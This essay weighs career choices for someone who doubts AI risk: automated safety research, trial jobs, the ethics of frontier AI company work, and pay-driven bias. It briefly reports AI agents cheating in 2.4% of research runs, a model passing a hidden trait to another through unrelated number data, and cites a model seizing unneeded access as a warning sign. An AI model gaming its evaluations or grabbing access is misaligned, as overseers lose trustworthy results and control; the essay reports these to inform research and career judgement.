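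AI may learn a job during the years a person spends training for it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten faults in small models, including deception, flattery and making things up. Groups of five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, spent up to 48 hours on each fault. They read earlier research, invented training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and shared their results. For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in the field had up to eight hours each to propose a method for one fault, drawn from seven of the ten.

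The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150. Starting the agents off with a human idea didn't improve their results.

The comparison was unfair to the humans, who couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' score was inflated because it was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both flaws. They caught agents cheating in 2.4% of runs and excluded those runs. The task was also unusually convenient for the agents, because each fault already had several tests that produced a score. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones.

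This is awkward for a doubter who hoped to do technical research. The faults that are easiest to score are often the ones ordinary users notice, such as flattery and invented facts. AI may therefore take over the safety research that is useful whether or not superintelligence is dangerous before it takes over the research that matters only if it is. Designing good tests is a partial exception, since people will want reliable tests of AI products whatever happens.

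AI is also doing more of the research at the companies that build it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In October, agents completed without human help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) reports that OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development.

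A student who starts a two-year course now should expect AI agents to do much of the routine work by the time they finish. The student may still be useful, because for a while a researcher who can direct fifty agents may achieve far more than researchers do today. Some other jobs may last longer because people want to deal with a person. A minister needs advisers who can be held responsible for their advice, and a whistleblower will probably want to meet the reporter.

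How much training to do depends on how long a person's work will keep mattering. Suppose you could start a safety job now, or take a two-year course first and then achieve twice as much each year. If people's work stops mattering after three years, starting now gives you three years' worth of results and the course gives you two. If it stops mattering after ten, starting now gives you 10 and the course gives you 16. The two choices are equal at four years. Someone who thinks three and ten years are the only possibilities should take the course unless they are at least 86% sure of the shorter one.

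In 80,000 Hours' *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant*, Benjamin Todd, one of the organisation's founders, describes three scenarios that range from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He argues that not everyone has to plan for the shortest timeline, because a senior government official could do a lot in the next two years, while a new graduate has far less influence today and might do better to build skills for a slower future.

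A young doubter could build those skills in another field. 80,000 Hours still advertises junior jobs in global health and animal welfare, because it thinks people can learn things there that will help them work on AI later, and it hopes they will eventually switch. A doubter who never switches will still have done something useful, and 80,000 Hours concedes that it could be wrong about which jobs matter most.

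### What is a trial worth?

A person doesn't have to choose a whole career at once. Suppose you think there is a 0.3 chance that safety work would suit you and achieve something. It would be worth 100 if it did and nothing if it didn't, while your present job is worth 40. On average, safety work is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30, so with no further information your present job is the better choice.

Now suppose you can try the work first, and that the trial gives the right answer 75% of the time. The chance that it encourages you is

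0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.40.

The first part of that sum, 0.225, is the chance that the trial encourages you and is right. After an encouraging trial, the chance that safety work is worth 100 is therefore 0.225 ÷ 0.40, or about 56%. The work is now worth 56.25 on average, so you should switch. After a discouraging trial, the chance falls to 12.5%, and you should keep your job. The average result of trying first is

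0.40 × 56.25 + 0.60 × 40 = 46.5.

That is 6.5 more than you would get by staying put, so the trial is worthwhile if you lose less than 6.5 by doing it. If the 40 stands for 40 more years in your present job, the limit is six and a half years of that work, and three months of leave would be well worth it.

The trial is valuable only because it might change your decision. If it were right less than about 61% of the time, even an encouraging result wouldn't justify switching. A more sceptical person, who started with a 0.1 chance instead of 0.3, would need a trial that was right at least 86% of the time.

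How much you can learn from a trial depends on what you are unsure about. A few months of research can show whether you are good at it, whether you enjoy it and whether anyone uses the results, but not whether a superintelligence would try to take power. If your 0.3 is mainly the chance that AI is dangerous, a trial will be hardly more accurate than a coin toss, and you would learn more from the evidence about how AI systems behave.

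The calculation can also justify applying at long odds. One applicant, whose diary appears in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), spent 22 hours on a full application to MATS. The acceptance rate is only 5.7%, but if a three-month trial is worth six years of your present work, after subtracting what you give up to do it, that chance is worth about four months of work. Even at a tenth of that chance, the expected gain would exceed the 22 hours. This reasoning fails if you can learn the same things with less effort, which is often possible.

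### Cheap trials, and when to change your mind

A would-be researcher with basic programming skills and access to a suitable chip can start at home, using the code and tests that Chen and colleagues have published. They could choose one fault, try to reduce it, and compare the result with the agents' best method. Someone interested in policy could write a two-page memo on a bill and ask a legislator's assistant whether it was useful. A programmer could look for flaws in software whose owner pays people to report them, and a writer could offer an editor one story about AI. Each of these projects takes days or weeks and doesn't require quitting a job.

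If that goes well, a fellowship or a few months of leave is a better test, because the work is closer to the actual job. Newcomers sometimes make important discoveries. For example, fellows on Anthropic's programme showed that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. They had a model with a preference for owls produce sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls.

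A long trial can also mislead a doubter, because someone who spends three months among people who worry about AI will probably come out more worried, whether or not they have seen new evidence. Writing down your probability and your reasons beforehand makes this easier to notice. If the number has gone up, you should be able to name the fact or argument that raised it.

It also helps to decide in advance which results would make you continue or stop. It would be a good sign if a stranger used something you made, an employer offered to pay for more of it, or you kept working on it when nobody was checking. It would be a bad sign if an AI agent could do your best work for $4 an hour, if after several months you still couldn't explain how success would make anyone safer, or if you dreaded going to work, even if the argument for the work still seemed sound.

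Rejection is weaker evidence than it feels. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that you are suited to the work, and that each programme makes offers to 20% of suitable applicants and 2% of unsuitable ones. One rejection should lower your estimate only to 45%, because most suitable people are rejected too. Five should lower it to about 27% if the programmes judged you independently, but the drop should be smaller if they all marked you down for the same gap in your CV. You may learn more from one employer who reads your work closely and explains what is wrong with it than from all five rejections.

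## May a doubter take a job building advanced AI?

A doubter who has decided against safety work may still get an offer from a company that builds the most powerful AI systems, perhaps at several times their present salary. Turning down safety work leaves some good undone, but helping to build these systems might increase a risk to eight billion people, almost none of whom agreed to it.

Even a doubter who puts the risk at 1% can have reason to refuse the job. One expert quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, a collection of views on jobs that advance AI capabilities, estimated the field's size from the roughly 6,000 authors at a leading AI conference in 2021. Suppose 6,000 people do the relevant work, and doubling their number would raise the risk from 1% to 1.05%. By the formula used for safety work, one more person would add a one-in-8.3-million chance of catastrophe, or about 1,000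 expected deaths. With 60,000 people in the field, one more person would add about 100 expected deaths.

These inputs are guesses, and anyone who distrusts the estimate of 2,000 lives saved by a safety career should distrust this one too. But some doubts apply to only one of the two estimates. If nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, safety research may achieve little, but building superintelligence faster could still do a lot of harm.

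People impose small risks on each other all the time. A driver might kill a pedestrian, and we don't think driving is wrong. But the average driver kills far less than one person in a lifetime, and pedestrians can vote for lower speed limits. The public has had much less say over how fast companies build AI.

80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* offers a rough test. Many people would accept a job whose benefits are about 100 times its harm, though some would ask for 10 times and others for 1,000. If the ratio is lower than that, it matters whether the harm is a means to the benefit or a side effect, whether the people harmed consent, and whether the job exploits anyone. If the harm is a side effect, benefits of two to five times the harm might be enough. The harm from an AI engineer's work is a side effect, since the work can succeed without anyone dying, but the people at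 risk haven't consented.

Suppose the engineer gives away $125,000 a year for 40 years. At $5,000 a life, that saves 1,000 people, as many as the job kills in expectation. A post from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2013) explains why many people wouldn't think this is enough. Causing a harm generally seems worse than an equal benefit seems good, so bombing a target seems wrong if it would kill 100 civilians and save 101 others. If the benefits must be two to five times the harm, the engineer has to give away a total of $10 million to $25 million. At a risk of 0.1%, $1 million to $2.5 million would be enough.

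### Does it matter that someone else would take the job?

The engineer might reply that refusing the job changes nothing because somebody else will take it. If the replacement would do nine tenths as much, taking the job adds 100 expected deaths instead of 1,000.

In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), 80,000 Hours argues that it is a weak reply to say someone else would take the job anyway. A company that offers you a job probably thinks you would do it better than the next applicant, and if the work is harmful, doing it better causes more harm. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that these companies are short of talented people, so the person you displace may join another team.

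A post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre questions MacAskill's use of replaceability. MacAskill mentions that speculating on wheat can do harm, but doesn't treat this harm as a further reason to choose a different job. The post suggests this is because he thinks someone else would do the speculating anyway.

Suppose your manager tells you to empty a tanker of solvent into a river and has a second driver ready to do it if you refuse. If you do it, the river ends up no dirtier than if you had refused. Most people would still say that you poisoned it, and the town could fairly ask you to help pay for the clean-up. If both drivers excuse themselves by saying the other would have done it anyway, the river gets poisoned, even though they could have prevented it by both refusing.

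Refusing a job makes less difference if someone else would take it, and an honest estimate should account for that, but whoever takes the job is still responsible for the work. Replaceability also reduces the credit for any benefits, so an engineer who says the harm would have happened anyway can't also claim to have brought forward a cure for cancer.

### Could the benefits justify the risk?

Those benefits could be very large. If doubling the workforce would bring superintelligence a year sooner, one more engineer would bring it about two hours sooner. With 62 million people dying each year, that would save about 15,000 lives if superintelligence prevented nearly all deaths, or 1,500 if it had only a one-in-ten chance of doing so. For someone who counts only people now alive, even the lower figure is more than the 1,000 deaths.

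This is a serious argument for taking the job. The people who bear the risk are also the people who might benefit, so the case is less like the river and more like giving everyone an experimental medicine. But doctors ask permission before they do that. The benefit is only one and a half times the harm, and if future generations count, the harm is greater. A doubter who thinks superintelligence is impossible can't use the argument, because the miracle cures depend on superintelligence. For that person, the job's benefits and harms are those of ordinary software.

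### Is honest doubt an excuse?

The doubter might also say that they have considered the question honestly, think the risk is negligible, and do nothing wrong by acting on that belief. On LessWrong, a forum that often discusses AI risk, an Anthropic employee wrote that working at an AI company involves less of a moral failing than working for a tobacco company, even though it could do far more harm, because most AI staff don't believe they are doing that harm. A critic replied that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year and superintelligence could kill 8 billion, and that AI staff have heard the warnings, some of them from their own chief executives. Another argued that someone who works hard for a company that turns out to be a scam owes its victims something, whatever they believed at the time. The employee granted that it could be reasonable to accuse AI staff of negligence or wilful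 ignorance.

That seems the right standard. We blame an engineer for a bridge collapse if they never checked the calculations, but not if nobody could have foreseen the fault. Someone who has studied the best arguments on both sides and still thinks the risk is one in a million has a good defence. On the guesses above, their job would cause a tenth of a death in expectation. A doubter whose estimate moves between 2% and 20% within a week can't use this defence, because they don't believe the risk is negligible. Neither can someone who thinks all the estimates are worthless, since that gives them no more reason to believe in a tiny risk than in a large one.

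The Anthropic employee works on capabilities because they think it reduces existential risk on balance, so they aren't a doubter in this sense, but they see about a 25% chance that the work is a horrible mistake. At those odds, the job does more good than harm in expectation only if the harm it would do if they are wrong is less than three times the good it would do if they are right. They also think capabilities work at other AI companies is probably quite bad for the world.

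### What experts have advised

80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered well informed whether someone who wants to reduce the risk should take jobs that advance capabilities. Eleven replied, all by mid-2023. One said that nobody has a plan for stopping AGI from destroying the world, so people should work only for companies that don't push the frontier and that keep their research secret. Another offered the rule "don't advance capabilities" and argued that some safety problems mainly need time. For example, a problem might take 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one. If humanity has only 5 years once AGI exists, work on the problem has to start well before AGI arrives, and building AGI sooner leaves less time for it.

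A third expert thought capabilities work at a large company was probably good if the person also helped AI companies trust each other and deal honestly with the public. But the same expert thought that if that person had an idea that would bring AGI six months sooner, telling their employer would probably do harm. Others thought one engineer makes little difference to the pace of AI development, and that the skills and connections gained on the job could easily outweigh the harm. One told students not to worry, because most student projects don't matter much. Another listed six considerations pointing in different directions and said nobody should be confident of the answer.

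The favourable replies support a doubter less than they seem to. Most of them justify the job by the good that a worried person could do later or from inside the company. A doubter who doesn't plan to do such good can argue only that one engineer hardly matters, which the estimate of 1,000 deaths already takes into account.

### Training models, selling them and using them

Jobs at the same company can differ greatly in how much they speed up the arrival of dangerous AI. 80,000 Hours thinks that building larger models speeds it up most, and that better designs and data may also matter a lot. Coxon worked on pretraining, which is therefore one of the hardest jobs to defend. In its 2024 update, 80,000 Hours thought that refining finished models and building products with them mattered less, although good products attract investment that pays for the next model. Since then, reinforcement learning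 after pretraining has become a major source of new abilities, so a post-training job may now advance AI capabilities as much as a pretraining job does.

Sales, marketing and fundraising jobs help an AI company grow, even though they don't make its models more capable. 80,000 Hours advises people to avoid these jobs unless they trust the company's leaders and structure enough to want it to succeed.

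A person can refuse a pretraining job and still use a chatbot without being a hypocrite, much as someone can refuse to drill for oil and still take the bus. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters adds a small subscription fee to a company's revenue. A programmer who uses an existing model to help a hospital sort its scans does little to bring superintelligence closer, and the work mostly affects patients.

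### Do safety staff inside AI companies help?

People who agree that AI is dangerous still disagree about safety jobs at leading companies. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that such jobs do harm on average. It says that safety methods help companies sell their models, a point Nielsen also makes, and that research on dangerous abilities can give other people ideas for building them. A second LessWrong writer tells software engineers never to work at a leading AI company, because most safety work there either helps the company build larger models or gives it an excuse to.

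One reply is that companies need employees who understand safety methods, or nobody will apply them. Another commenter thought that if a company had a 20% chance of making superintelligence safe, raising it to 20.01% would be an incredible achievement for one person. A critic answered that the same person might also speed the company up, leaving researchers elsewhere with less time. Much of this disagreement depends on how people will solve alignment, if they do. People inside the companies are best placed to find the solution if it comes from experiments on the newest models, but helping those companies move faster is a mistake if it needs many years of more basic research.

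Employees can also act as whistleblowers and leave a written record of their concerns, as a participant in *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked* pointed out. Another said that this would justify having safety staff there only if some of them had the courage to do it. Junior staff may never see the most important information, and a company can move a known whistleblower away from sensitive work. But employees do have some influence. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* reports that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments.

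Doubting the danger doesn't settle whether someone may take such a job, because a lower risk reduces both the good and the harm the job could do. Security jobs are easier to defend than most, since 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful systems from theft is useful whether or not the company is responsible.

### How pay and colleagues can shape a doubt

A lucrative job offer gives someone a motive to doubt that advanced AI is dangerous. One expert consulted by 80,000 Hours had noticed that people at AI companies tend to believe, or come to believe, that alignment will be fairly easy, and suspected that this was largely because of wishful thinking and a desire to fit in. Another said that someone might join to learn the technology, make friends with AI researchers, grow fond of the systems, and eventually agree that the risk is overblown, without ever hearing an argument that would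 have persuaded them at the start.

Shares can have a similar effect. Coxon, who had given up his Anthropic shares, told Axios he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". An Anthropic employee who holds shares wrote that they had never noticed the money affecting their advice, and thought their colleagues and the status of the job biased them far more. Someone replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them.

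Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, is much harsher. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025), she tells people who join these companies to influence them that they are deluded and should quit. That is too sweeping, because OpenAI staff did obtain some commitments. But one reader took a useful point from her post: almost everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them, and they can't all be right.

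A doubt that appeared after the job offer needs checking as much as a worry picked up during a trial, though none of this shows that a well-paid doubter is wrong. To check it, the doubter could imagine that a company wanted to build a chemical plant beside their children's school, gave the same arguments for its safety, and offered them nothing. If the arguments would no longer satisfy them, the salary is probably part of the reason they accept those arguments about AI.

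### What to settle before joining

Deciding what would make you leave is easier before you depend on the salary. 80,000 Hours advises people to stay financially and psychologically able to quit and to keep friends outside the company. In practice, that means living on much less than you earn and not taking out a mortgage that only an AI company's salary can pay. Companies often reward people for staying until their shares vest, so it makes sense to set a date well before then to review the decision.

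A doubter should know what work the job involves before accepting it. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try for other roles instead. Someone who would accept product work but not frontier training should say so before joining, and treat it as a reason to leave if the company later forces them into frontier training.

They should also find out what they can say in public during the job and afterwards. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to make departing staff sign agreements that barred them from criticising it or revealing that they had signed. Before Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he agreed that he would need the company's approval to publish anything about his work there, but could otherwise write freely as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He said that being unable to do the public writing he wanted would be a strong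 reason to leave.

The remaining conditions should be events that a person can recognise when they happen. "If the company becomes irresponsible" is too vague, because each small step can seem reasonable at the time. Better conditions would be the company dropping a published safety commitment or releasing a model against its own testers' advice. A doubter should also include evidence about AI itself, such as a model seizing access it doesn't need during an ordinary task. They could give the list to a friend who doesn't work in AI and ask to review it together every six months.
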